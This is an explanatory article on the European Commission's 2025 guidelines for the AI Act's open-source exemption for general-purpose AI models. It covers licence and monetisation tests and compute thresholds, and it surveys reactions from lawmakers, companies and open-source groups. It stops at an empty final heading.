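# The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act's open-source exemption, and the reactions to them

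## What the AI Act asks of model providers and what it spares open-source releases

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts apply from different dates. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The large language models behind chatbots are one example. Anyone who places such a model on the EU market has to document it, but providers of some open-source models have to document less.

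The Act sets out the conditions for the exemption in one long clause about licences and published information. Developers release their models on such varied terms that much about how the clause applies is open to dispute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* give the interpretation of the EU's executive, which also enforces this part of the law. The Commission published them on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply.

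### The duties

The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a GPAI model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. They apply even if the model is free or the provider is based outside the EU. Uploading a model to a public repository for download counts as placing it on the market, and the European Commission treats the uploader as the provider, not the company that hosts the repository. If a consortium has a model built and releases it, the coordinator is usually the provider.

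Article 53(1) of the Act sets four duties, whose contents the European Commission describes in a set of questions and answers on the guidelines.

- Under point (a), the provider writes technical documentation for the authorities. It covers the model's architecture, how the provider trained and tested it, the data, the computing resources, the energy consumption and the results of evaluations. The provider hands it over only if the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, asks for it.
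- Under point (b), the provider writes separate documentation for downstream providers, the businesses that build AI systems on the model. They learn what tasks it is meant for, what uses are acceptable, what goes in and comes out, what tools and infrastructure they need, and where the training data came from. They have duties of their own under the Act and can hardly meet them without knowing the model's limits, so the provider has to offer this information unprompted.
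- Under point (c), the provider adopts a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Rights holders in the EU can reserve their works against automated text and data mining, and the policy has to include finding and respecting those reservations. One policy can serve all of a provider's models.
- Under point (d), the provider publishes a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training. It needs one for each model it places on the market.

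Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there.

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) contain the open-source exemption. It covers models released under a free and open-source licence whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training), architecture and usage information are public. The Commission sets out detailed tests for these conditions. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models about as capable as the most advanced ones.

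| Duty | Article | Qualifying open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | 53(1)(a) | Lifted | Applies |
| Documentation for downstream providers | 53(1)(b) | Lifted | Applies |
| Copyright policy | 53(1)(c) | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | 53(1)(d) | Applies | Applies |
| EU representative, for non-EU providers | 54 | Lifted | Applies |

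The European Commission takes its reasons for lifting three duties from recital 102, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act. The first is that open-source models can help research, innovation and growth in the EU economy. The second is that these models are already transparent if their weights, architecture and usage information are public, so there is less need to require transparency documents from their providers.

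That second argument fits some of the lifted duties better than others. A developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and proper instructions has given downstream companies much of what their documentation would contain. It fits less well for the file for the authorities, which includes the training process and the evaluation results, because nobody can read those from the weights. The duty to appoint an EU representative has little to do with transparency, and the case for lifting it seems to rest on innovation alone. The AI Office can still request information from an exempt provider in, say, Canada, but the provider may have no file ready and no one in the EU for the Office to contact.

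The Commission lifts the documentation requirement largely because an open release already supplies that information. It keeps the copyright policy and the training summary because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer dealt with copyright. For a small developer, this makes the exemption narrower than its name suggests, since someone still has to work out what went into the training set and write it up for the public.

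### The two compute thresholds

These rules apply only to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which the Act defines in terms that a developer can't easily check, such as "significant generality" and a "wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission therefore uses training compute as a stand-in, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Under its indicative test, a model is a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text.

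The Act itself sets the higher threshold in Article 51(2), which presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

For the common kind of language model, a large dense transformer, the guidelines give a rule of thumb: C ≈ 6 × P × D. Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The six stands for roughly six operations per parameter for each token. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

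C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about seven times the lower threshold and about a fourteenth of the higher one, so the model is a GPAI model but is not presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, which would not change either classification. If the release meets the open-source conditions, the provider must meet only two of the obligations in the table, the copyright policy and the training summary.

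Whether a model crosses the line depends as much on the amount of training data as on the number of parameters. One of the Commission's reference models has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and puts it below the line. Another has only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and its 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP put it above. A dense model trained on the 15 trillion tokens of the worked example would reach 10^25 FLOP at about 111 billion parameters. A developer who goes much beyond that size can expect to lose the exemption, however permissive the licence.

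Providers count different compute toward each threshold. For the lower one, they count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, while for the higher one they also count other compute, such as what they used to generate synthetic training data that they keep private. They need not count the training of a larger "parent" model from which they distilled a smaller one, so a small open model still counts as small even if it learned from a very large one.

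Neither threshold is absolute. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model even at 10^24 FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP may be one. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP, or will foreseeably do so, must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue in the same notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. Because the Commission compares the model with the most advanced current models and considers how far it exceeds the threshold, the argument should become easier to make for a model just over the threshold as the most advanced models improve. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, and an open-source provider would then lose the exemption once notified of the decision.

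Someone who modifies another provider's GPAI model, including an open one, becomes a provider only if the modification changes the model significantly. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or further training on about 5 trillion tokens, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. Those who become providers this way have to document only their own modification and the data they used for it.

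### Releases outside the duties altogether

Non-commercial releases need no exemption. The duties in the table, including the copyright policy and the training summary, apply only when a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act's definition expressly covers commercial supply without payment, so a company that gives its weights away as part of its business is still a provider.

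Article 2(6) of the Act excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, and the definition of a GPAI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission considered such models when it chose the 10^23 FLOP threshold. From its earlier reference list, it dropped several smaller models that academic groups and research non-profits had trained only for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

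The guidelines list a first upload to a public hub as an example of placing a model on the market, but they have no test of their own for when a university's or a hobbyist's upload becomes commercial. For that, they refer readers to the Commission's general guide to EU product rules and to a case-by-case assessment.

### How much the guidelines count for

The guidelines do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the AI Act, and a provider that thinks the European Commission has misread the law may act on its own reading. But the Commission has exclusive power to enforce the duties on GPAI models and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them is relying on winning in court later.

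Following the guidelines is safer but gives no guarantee. The Court could read the exemption more narrowly than the Commission does, and the Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines as it gains experience or the Court issues rulings.

### The timetable, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require corrective measures up to a recall from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported the next day that enforcement had begun on schedule. An open-source provider that wrongly relies on the exemption can now be fined for not writing the required documents.

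Providers who placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline to the model's whole lifecycle, and it treats a provider's later work on the same large training run as part of the same model. A developer who now publishes a newly tuned version of its own early-2025 model therefore seems to keep the later deadline. These providers also don't have to retrain old models if they can't reconstruct what went into them, or if doing so would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify the resulting gaps in the copyright policy and the training summary, both of which open-source providers still have to produce.

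In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act for the first time. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It is best known for postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain systems used in employment or medical devices. It amends no article between 50 and 56, so Articles 53 and 54 and the compute presumption in Article 51 are unchanged. It also does not change the provisions that set the 2025, 2026 and 2027 dates for models.

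Providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 53. The Omnibus removes the Commission's power to give such a code general validity through a formal implementing act. The Commission now assesses whether the code is adequate, taking into account the opinion of a board of member states, and publishes the result.

The other change affects companies that build someone else's model into a high-risk system. Article 25(4), as the European Parliament and Council have reworded it, requires the maker of the system and the supplier of the model to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying a GPAI model. The Omnibus also makes breaches of this paragraph punishable by a fine. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 at the earliest, along with the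 other postponed rules. An open-model developer who is exempt from giving downstream companies documentation under Article 53 may then need a written agreement with some of them under Article 25. The amended paragraph has no special procedure for a company that downloaded the weights from a public hub and has never dealt with the developer.

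## How the Commission reads the open-source conditions

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Article 53(2) requires a model to have a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information to be public. The Commission interprets recital 103 as adding a third condition, that the provider does not monetise the model. It explains all three conditions in paragraphs 76 to 92 of the guidelines.

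A provider that fails any one condition loses the whole exemption. For example, a developer that publishes its model's weights and an excellent manual but bans commercial use in the licence must produce the same documents as the provider of a closed model. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) calls the conditions "stringent".

There is a good case for reading the conditions strictly, because the exemption rests largely on the openness of the model. A model is not open to people who have to pay, ask permission or stay below a certain size to use it, and they may be the very businesses that need the documents. The Commission also avoids arguments over names by looking at what a licence allows, since a developer can call any model open. In its questions and answers, it reserves the exemption for models under a "truly free and open-source license".

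### The four freedoms

The European Commission understands a licence as a grant of permissions on stated terms. It understands "free and open-source" licensing as using copyright to spread a model widely and encourage others to develop it, rather than to exclude them as copyright normally allows. For the purposes of the exemption, a licence is free and open-source only if it grants all four rights that the Commission takes from the Act.

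Access means that anyone interested has the right to obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. The provider may still take reasonable safety and security measures, such as verifying users' identities, provided they do not unfairly discriminate against anyone, and the Commission gives discrimination by country of origin as an example. The Commission does not discuss providers whose staff approve each download by hand. If staff refused people for reasons unrelated to safety, it would be hard to describe the model as available to anyone interested.

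The Commission reads the condition on use as requiring the licence to guarantee that the original provider will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict people's use of the model or charge them for it. A clause letting the provider withdraw permission at any time would be hard to reconcile with this guarantee, although the Commission does not mention such clauses.

The right to modify means that anyone may alter the model, again without payment or other restrictions. The Commission counts fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, as a form of modification.

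The right to distribute lets people who access, use or modify the model pass it on. The provider may attach limited conditions, often just that they credit the authors and keep the copyright notice. The right also covers modified versions. Otherwise the right to modify would be much less useful, because a software company could adapt a model to Finnish medical records for its own use but could not give the result to a hospital.

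The Commission accepts both broad families of open-source software licence, permissive and share-alike. Permissive licences require little more than attribution, so a company can change the model and sell the result on closed terms. Share-alike (copyleft) licences require people who distribute the model or a derivative to do so on the same or comparable terms. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* also concludes that both families qualify, although the Commission's paragraph on distribution, taken alone, seems to favour permissive licences. The share-alike duty that the Commission describes applies when someone distributes the model, so a company that adapts a model and keeps it in-house would not have to share it.

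### Safety restrictions

A licence must generally permit use for any purpose. The European Commission allows one exception, in paragraph 84, for "specific, safety-oriented terms" that reasonably restrict use in applications or domains where it poses a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restriction must be proportionate to that risk and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria that do not unfairly target particular categories of users or other actors.

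This allowance addresses the objection that a responsible developer may not want to license its model for every use. Without it, a developer that prohibited the use of its model for building weapons would have lost the exemption.

The Commission gives no example of an acceptable term, so developers have to work from the criteria. A ban on using the model to design biological weapons should pass, since the application is specific and the danger is plain. A ban on any use the provider considers harmful looks much weaker, because it names no application and depends on the provider's opinion. A term that shut out the provider's competitors would fail, because it targets a category of users and has nothing to do with safety. Other cases are less clear. A developer might forbid all medical use because bad medical advice can kill people, but the ban would also cover a hospital that wanted to sort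 its appointment letters, and the Commission might well find it disproportionate.

### Terms that disqualify a licence

In paragraph 83 the European Commission gives four examples of restrictions that rule out the exemption:

- The licence limits the model to non-commercial use or to research.
- The licence forbids people to distribute the model or its components.
- The licence restricts use above a certain number of users, for example by requiring an additional licence from companies with more than a set number of monthly active users.
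- The licence requires people to obtain separate commercial licences for specific uses.

These are only examples, and a different restriction can also disqualify a licence if it takes away one of the four rights.

If a licence requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to negotiate separately, the provider loses the exemption. This may surprise developers, because such a clause leaves nearly everyone free to use the model as they like, including a university or a start-up with 5,000 users. The provider loses the exemption even toward these users because the Commission considers what the licence grants to people in general. The Commission reasonably argues that a start-up building its product on the model needs to know that it can keep using the model if the product succeeds. A user threshold leaves that decision to the provider, who by then may be a competitor.

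Models released under research-only licences do not qualify for the exemption, which is awkward for laboratories that want to share their work without letting others sell it. Some of these laboratories may not need the exemption, since the duties do not apply to a model that nobody places on the market. But a company that publishes a model under a research-only licence as part of its business has to write the documentation.

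### When the Commission counts a model as monetised

A model whose licence grants all four rights (access, use, modification and distribution) can still fail to qualify for the exemption, because the Commission also considers how the provider makes money from it. Article 53(2) does not mention money, but Recital 103 denies the open-source exceptions to components that are "provided against a price or otherwise monetised". The Commission infers that a provider may not require payment for any of the four rights, and that monetisation includes strategies other than charging a price. In its later answers to the public, the Commission has made this part of the licence condition, asking for a licence that allows all four "without monetisation".

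The European Commission lists four situations that count:

- The provider uses dual licensing or something comparable, so that academic use is free but commercial use, or use above a certain scale, costs money.
- The provider charges for technical support or other services that are inseparable from the model or its security, and the model would not work or be accessible without them.
- Users have to buy support, training and maintenance services to access the model.
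- The provider hosts the model exclusively on its own platform or website and makes users pay for access. This includes sites that people can enter for free but that show them paid advertisements.

The first situation overlaps with the disqualifying licence terms, so a licence with a paid tier for large companies fails on two grounds. The Commission's wording may allow another practice that is also called dual licensing. A company could offer everyone, including businesses, a free share-alike licence, so that nobody would have to pay to use the model commercially, and sell a second licence to customers who would rather not share their changes.

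The second situation covers releases that are nominally free but cannot be used without paying. For example, a provider might let anyone download encrypted weights but sell the decryption key as part of a support contract.

It is less obvious why advertising should count, since users pay nothing. If the provider's site is the only place to get the model, a fee to enter the site is in effect a fee for the model. With advertising, the advertisers pay instead. They are buying the attention of people who came for the model and cannot get it without seeing the advertisements, so the provider still earns money from access.

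The word "exclusively" matters because a developer can offer the same model in more than one way. For example, a developer might run a chatbot with advertisements and also put the weights on a public hub for free download. People who dislike the advertisements can run the model themselves, so the chatbot is optional. The hub does not count against the developer either, because under recital 103 making a component available through an open repository is not in itself monetisation.

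Exclusive hosting will probably rarely decide a case on its own. If people can use the model on a website but cannot download it, the provider has not made the weights public and so does not qualify for the exemption anyway. If they can download it after paying, and the licence allows redistribution, the first customer can post a free copy elsewhere, which would end the exclusivity.

### Personal data

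The European Commission treats a demand for personal data like a demand for money, although it says that the protection of personal data is a fundamental right and that such data is therefore not a commodity. The provider loses the exemption if people can access, use, modify or redistribute the model only by letting someone collect or process their personal data. The only exception is processing strictly limited to the security of the model, with no commercial or financial gain. Recital 103 lists slightly more permitted purposes.

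This limits the user verification that the Commission allows under the access condition. A provider may ask for a name and an email address before a download to keep out people it has good reason to consider dangerous. If it then adds the addresses to a marketing list, it has taken something of commercial value in exchange for the model. The provider may therefore have to check how its sales department uses the form, as well as checking the licence. EU data protection law applies to the form in either case.

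### What providers may sell

The European Commission allows providers to sell services alongside an open model if the services are purely optional and people are free to use the model without them. These services can include support, update systems, extensions, plug-ins and premium versions of the model with advanced features. Freshfields takes the same view of optional services, although it thinks the Commission reads monetisation broadly overall.

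This reading leaves room for most of the ways companies have long made money from open-source software. A developer can release a model's weights, sell access to a copy on its own servers, and charge banks for help installing it. None of this affects someone who downloads the weights and runs them on a home computer. If the Commission had treated all related income as monetisation, the exemption would have been of little use to any company that needs revenue, and this would have undermined the Act's aim of encouraging growth through open models.

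The conditions are hard to apply when the free version of a model is too poor to be useful. The Commission asks whether paid services affect the model's "usability or free usage". A company that held back a few advanced features for paying customers would pass. Its case would be weaker if it released the model with a serious security flaw and sold the repair, which resembles the paid security services on the Commission's list of monetised situations. The Commission also treats later versions from the same large training run as one model, but does not explain whether a closed premium version therefore shares the free version's exemption.

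The Commission also makes an exception for transactions between microenterprises, which it does not count as monetisation. EU law defines a microenterprise as having fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. A four-person laboratory could therefore charge a three-person design studio without failing this test, but not an insurance company. A laboratory that sells to anyone who asks will eventually have a larger customer. The licence condition that access be free still applies.

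### What the provider must publish

The last condition concerns publication of the weights, the architecture and the usage information. In paragraph 91, the European Commission adds that their format, clarity and specificity must enable people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, as the licence entitles them to.

Offering the weights for download may therefore not be enough. If a provider released only a heavily compressed version that runs on a laptop but is impractical to train further, people would have a legal right to modify the model but no practical way to do it. The Commission does not discuss compressed releases, but releasing only such a version seems to fall short of its standard.

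The Commission sets no minimum for what developers must publish about a model's architecture. They would presumably have to publish enough for others to rebuild the structure that the weights fit into, such as the number and type of layers, because without it the weights are only a long list of numbers. Working code that loads the model would provide much of this information.

The Commission is more specific about usage information, which must cover at least:

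- the model's input and output modalities, meaning whether it takes in and produces text, images, sound or something else
- its capabilities
- its limitations

The information should also include the technical means that people need to build the model into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools. Where applicable, this may include the right configuration for the intended uses. Many developers already publish a short description called a model card with each release, and a good one could contain most of this information. A card that reported only benchmark scores would leave out the limitations and the instructions, so the provider would lose the exemption.

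Neither the training data nor the training code is on the list. A provider can keep both secret and still qualify, as long as it publishes the training summary that the Act requires of every provider. The Commission's reading follows the text of Article 53(2), which mentions neither. It also fits the purpose of helping people use and adapt a finished model, which they can do without the original data. They would need the data to reproduce the model from scratch or to check the developer's account of how it was made, but the exemption doesn't require that either be possible.

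Downstream companies lose the most from the exemption. Unlike other providers, an exempt provider does not have to tell them how it selected and cleaned its data, and the public summary will give them only part of that information.

### Checking a release

A provider judges for itself whether it qualifies, and the Commission may later disagree. Exempt providers must still cooperate with the authorities under Article 53(3). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, infers from the requests that the Office expects them to have already drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. A provider that has done neither because its model is open-source should be ready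 to show how it meets each condition. The Act also gives downstream providers that use the model a right to complain to the AI Office, which has set up a reporting channel for them.

A provider can apply the tests in the following order. If a model fails the first test, changing its licence will not help, so that test comes first.

1. Check for systemic risk. A model above 10^25 FLOP, or one that the Commission has designated, does not qualify unless the provider has successfully contested the classification.
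2. Read the licence for the four rights. Anyone must be able to obtain the model, use it, modify it, and distribute it in its original or modified form.
3. Go through every restriction that remains. Attribution, share-alike terms, fair user verification and proportionate safety terms are acceptable. Limits on commercial use, redistribution or the number of users are not.
4. Look for compulsory payment. Nobody should have to pay a fee, buy a service or visit a site with advertisements to get or use the model, except in a transaction between two microenterprises.
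5. Look for compulsory personal data. The provider may require it only for the security of the model, and may not profit from it.
6. Try to use the model with nothing but the published material. An outside developer should be able to load the weights, understand the architecture, learn what the model can and cannot do, and build it into a product.

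## What open-source groups, companies and civil society asked for, and what changed

The European Commission first consulted the public on an earlier version of these tests, which was stricter about money and had less detail on licences. It opened the consultation on 22 April 2025 with a press release, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), and closed it on 22 May. Respondents answered a survey about a working document, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, which gives the Office's preliminary reading of the rules for models.

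Much of the argument about open source took place outside that survey. Of the groups below, the trade associations AFME (banks) and BSA (software companies) responded to the consultation. A group of members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission before the consultation opened, and Microsoft sent a paper to a German ministry after it closed. Others published their own advice or criticism.

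### The April draft

Section 3.3.2 of the April draft has the same four rights as the final guidelines. In the draft, the AI Office allowed a licence to set conditions on use or distribution only if they required people to credit the provider or keep the same or comparable terms. It gave no examples of terms that would disqualify a licence, so developers had to work out from the general rule whether, say, a cap on the number of users was acceptable. It also made no exception for safety restrictions, so a licence whose only restriction was a ban on using the model to plan attacks on power stations would not have qualified.

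The AI Office's draft required the model "along with its associated services" to be free of charge. It counted technical support as monetisation unless buyer and seller were both microenterprises, and it made no exception for optional services. Under the draft's plain wording, a company that published its weights for anyone to download would have lost the exemption if it sold one hospital a support contract, even if nobody needed the contract to use the model. The Office had a basis for this in recital 103, which lists technical support as one way of monetising a model.

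In April, the AI Office also considered a model monetised if its provider used personal data collected from people's use of the model or accompanying services, unless the provider used the data exclusively to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. The AI Office wanted providers to publish the weights and supporting documentation in a usable form, but set no minimum for what the documentation had to cover.

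### The case for a strict definition

On 10 April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. In *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement of the AI act* (Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues, 2025), they complain that a handful of very large companies call their AI open source while restricting how people may use it. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published the letter. CADE's *EU lawmakers urge strict definition of open source AI in EU's AI Act* describes the signatories as progressive. Most are Social Democrats or Greens, but four are liberals and two belong to the centre-right European People's Party.

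The members argue that Parliament meant to exempt AI that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Legal compliance would then fall on whoever deployed the AI or built on it. This would give the open-source community room to experiment and smaller companies tools they could reuse. In the members' view, a restriction aimed at competitors defeats that purpose because it shuts out some of the businesses the exemption was meant to help. They cite Meta, which bans the use of its Llama models to train other AI and makes developers of highly successful products negotiate a special licence. They conclude that such AI is "only free and open until a business wants to compete with them."

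They also objected that these companies withhold code and information about training data. A small company that builds on such a model takes on duties under the Act but can't properly check the model for bias or for data protection and copyright problems. Sippel, Gregorová and colleagues urged the Commission to clarify that such AI is not open source under the Act. They also asked it to follow international work on a definition and to consider issuing its own guidance. In July the Commission added user thresholds to its list of disqualifying terms, but it did not make releasing the training data or training code a condition of the exemption.

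The Open Source Initiative has such a definition to offer. Maris, in *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, a set of slides by the Initiative's policy analyst in Brussels, presents its Open Source AI Definition as the remedy for "openwashing", the marketing of restricted models as open source. The Definition requires developers to:

- share all the training data that they legally and technically can
- say where others can obtain the data that they cannot share
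- describe all the data in enough detail for others to replicate the work
- release all the code for training and for processing the data

The exceptions for data that a developer cannot share are meant to make the definition workable for lawmakers, who must account for data protection and for copyright rules that differ between countries. Maris recalls an adviser to a member of Parliament admitting that the exemption was already in the Act and everybody was now wondering what open-source AI was. He also claims that there are only two visions of open-source AI in Brussels, Meta's and the Initiative's.

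The Open Source Initiative objects to restrictions on use even when their purpose is safety. Early drafts of the EU's code of practice for model providers required acceptable use policies and a ban on certain uses. The Initiative explains in *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules* that these requirements conflicted with its rule against discriminating between fields of endeavour, so a developer could not have both followed the code and been open source. It adds that the restrictions would not have worked, because downstream users could remove them or ignore the policy. The drafters made the policies optional in March 2025.

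The final guidelines are looser on use restrictions than the Initiative's own rules. A developer whose licence contains a narrow safety restriction can now get the exemption for a model that the Initiative would not call open source. The Commission does not require anyone to restrict use, so a developer who follows the Initiative's rules is unaffected.

Banks, as customers for these models, supported a strict reading of the exemption. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) complained in its *Consultation Response* (2025) that some manufacturers claim to offer open-source software under licences that significantly limit what firms can do with their models. It wanted the Commission to adopt the definition of open-source software in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and to deny the exemption to manufacturers who don't meet it. The Commission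 instead based its test on the AI Act's recitals.

### What companies wanted

Microsoft's *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* repeats and answers a question from the consultation survey, but Microsoft does not label it as a submission. According to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the consultation closed.

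Microsoft wanted monetisation to mean only the original provider's revenue from uses outside the open-source licence. Paid hosting, fine-tuning and adaptation would not count if the licence permitted them. There is some logic to this, since a permissive licence lets any company sell access to a hosted copy of the model, and it would be odd if only the developer lost the exemption for doing so. Microsoft also has an obvious interest in the definition because it sells hosted models through its cloud business.

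The Commission now allows most of what Microsoft wanted to protect, but it applies a different test, which is whether people can get and use the model without paying. If a provider offers a permissively licensed model only on its own paid platform, the model would apparently pass Microsoft's test, because the licence permits hosting for money, but the Commission counts paid-only access as monetisation.

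Microsoft argued that licences approved by the Open Source Initiative, such as MIT and Apache, meet the Act's definition. It said that restrictive licences do not, including Llama 4's and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which set rules on acceptable use. Microsoft thus agrees with the Initiative about restrictions but does not ask for training data or code, so there are at least three positions in Brussels on what counts as open-source AI.

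It also wanted the threshold for systemic risk, which is still 10^25 FLOP, raised to 10^26, arguing that the current one covers less capable models than the legislators intended. This change may matter more to developers of large open models than any definition of monetisation, because it would leave more of them eligible for the exemption. A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens could have about 1.1 trillion parameters before reaching the higher threshold, up from 111 billion under the current one.

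The trade association DIGITALEUROPE disagrees with Microsoft about RAIL. Its *Digital simplification package* (2025), published on 4 June, proposes amendments to the AI Act and is not a response to the consultation. It argues that licences with responsible-use clauses should qualify, because otherwise the Act would disadvantage developers who add ethical safeguards. The association also fears that developers who leave out such clauses might be held responsible when someone misuses their model.

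The Commission partly meets this request by allowing specific and proportionate safety restrictions, but "responsible use" can cover much more than these. DIGITALEUROPE also wanted confirmation that an open model keeps its exemption when another company builds it into a proprietary product, particularly after retraining. The Commission's section on the exemption does not address this, and the Digital Omnibus left Article 53 unchanged.

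The Business Software Alliance was more concerned with who counts as a provider. In a release about its response to the consultation, BSA (2025) called the compute thresholds arbitrary and asked for a test based on a model's core capabilities. It argued that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails should not have the same duties as the developer of a model with broad capabilities. BSA does not mention open source in the release, but the thresholds matter to anyone who adapts an open model.

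Meta's public position is that Llama is open source. In October 2024, six months before the April draft, Euronews (2024) quoted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had written that the company was taking steps towards "open source AI becoming the industry standard" and had called Llama a bedrock of AI innovation. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, argued in the same article that by blurring the term, Meta could hamper the development of AI that users control, and that a few companies would keep their edge. Meta did not answer Euronews's questions before publication.

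### Help for developers

Hugging Face (the largest public hub for open models), Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have mostly tried to help developers comply. The Linux Foundation began before there was a draft. On 3 April, Osborne (2025), in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, warned developers that the exemptions were "not blank cheques". He told them to check their licences against recital 102 and not to expect the exemption if they monetised their models. He could not yet say whether selling support would count as monetisation.

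Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation published a joint guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, on 4 August 2025, two days after the duties began to apply. They expect MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW, a permissive licence written for models, to qualify for the exemption. They give OLMo 2 as an example of an exempt model and Llama 3-8B as one that is not. They also list acceptable-use restrictions among the terms that disqualify a licence, although these are not among the Commission's four examples. But they add that proportionate safety restrictions may be permissible, which leaves it unclear whether a developer with an acceptable use policy can claim the exemption.

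In their guide, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation also point out that under the Cyber Resilience Act, supplying free and open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise should not count as a commercial activity. They suggest that the AI Act might work in a similar way. Small developers would welcome that reading, but it is hard to apply broadly because the exemption itself requires that the provider not monetise the model. If every unmonetised open release fell outside the duties altogether, few models would be left for the exemption to cover, and the providers of those releases would owe neither a copyright policy nor a training summary.

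In *The EU's AI Act at One Year*, Mozilla recalls that it had long pushed for duties on large AI laboratories, so that they could not pass all due diligence down to smaller developers. It was disappointed with the Commission's template for the training summary, which it found lacking in many respects, though parts of it matched recommendations that Mozilla had developed with Open Future, a European think tank.

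### Critics who want more transparency

Some critics think the exemption lets providers disclose too little. Open Future had helped argue for an exemption while Parliament was negotiating the Act. At that stage, the draft excluded all open-source general-purpose models from the open-source exception. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* asked Parliament to apply the exception to these models unless someone used them commercially or in high-risk settings. Creative Commons, Wikimedia, OpenForum Europe, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub and LAION also signed the letter.

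After negotiators agreed on the Act, Open Future objected that they had exempted open-source models from transparency duties on the assumption that open developers would be transparent voluntarily. It also saw a risk of openwashing, because there was no agreed standard for open-source AI. Its description of the exemption is fair for the documentation duties, which were lifted, but exempt providers still have to publish a training summary. Open Future made the objection long before the Commission wrote its tests for licences.

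The French consultancy inno3 made a similar complaint after the guidelines came out. Its *Open Source and AI* calls the Act's definition "minimalist" because it guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to reproduce the model. inno3 thinks that legislators designed the exemption hastily, with concepts borrowed from software licences, and that the definition invites openwashing by companies that publish a model but restrict its use. The openwashing criticism applies less to the guidelines, which rule out the most common commercial restrictions, but the Commission has done nothing to address the one about data.

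inno3 also finds the line on monetisation fuzzy and warns that hosting, fine-tuning or paid remote access may cost a provider the exemption. The guidelines seem more generous than that so long as the weights are free and the paid service is optional. The pressure for openness about data may grow from another direction. inno3 reports that in March 2026 Parliament adopted a report recommending that a protected work be presumed to have been used in training unless the provider is fully transparent about its data.

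A year after the guidelines, Mozilla co-founder Mitchell Baker was still worried about openwashing. In *Europe and Open Source AI*, Baker (2026) wants the AI Office or another public body to issue guidance to ensure that anyone claiming the exemption meets published criteria. The Commission has published criteria, but providers judge for themselves whether they meet them. Baker would also make the Initiative's definition a minimum for public funding and give more open projects more money and computing time. This would reward developers for releasing their data while leaving the exemption unchanged.

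### From April to July

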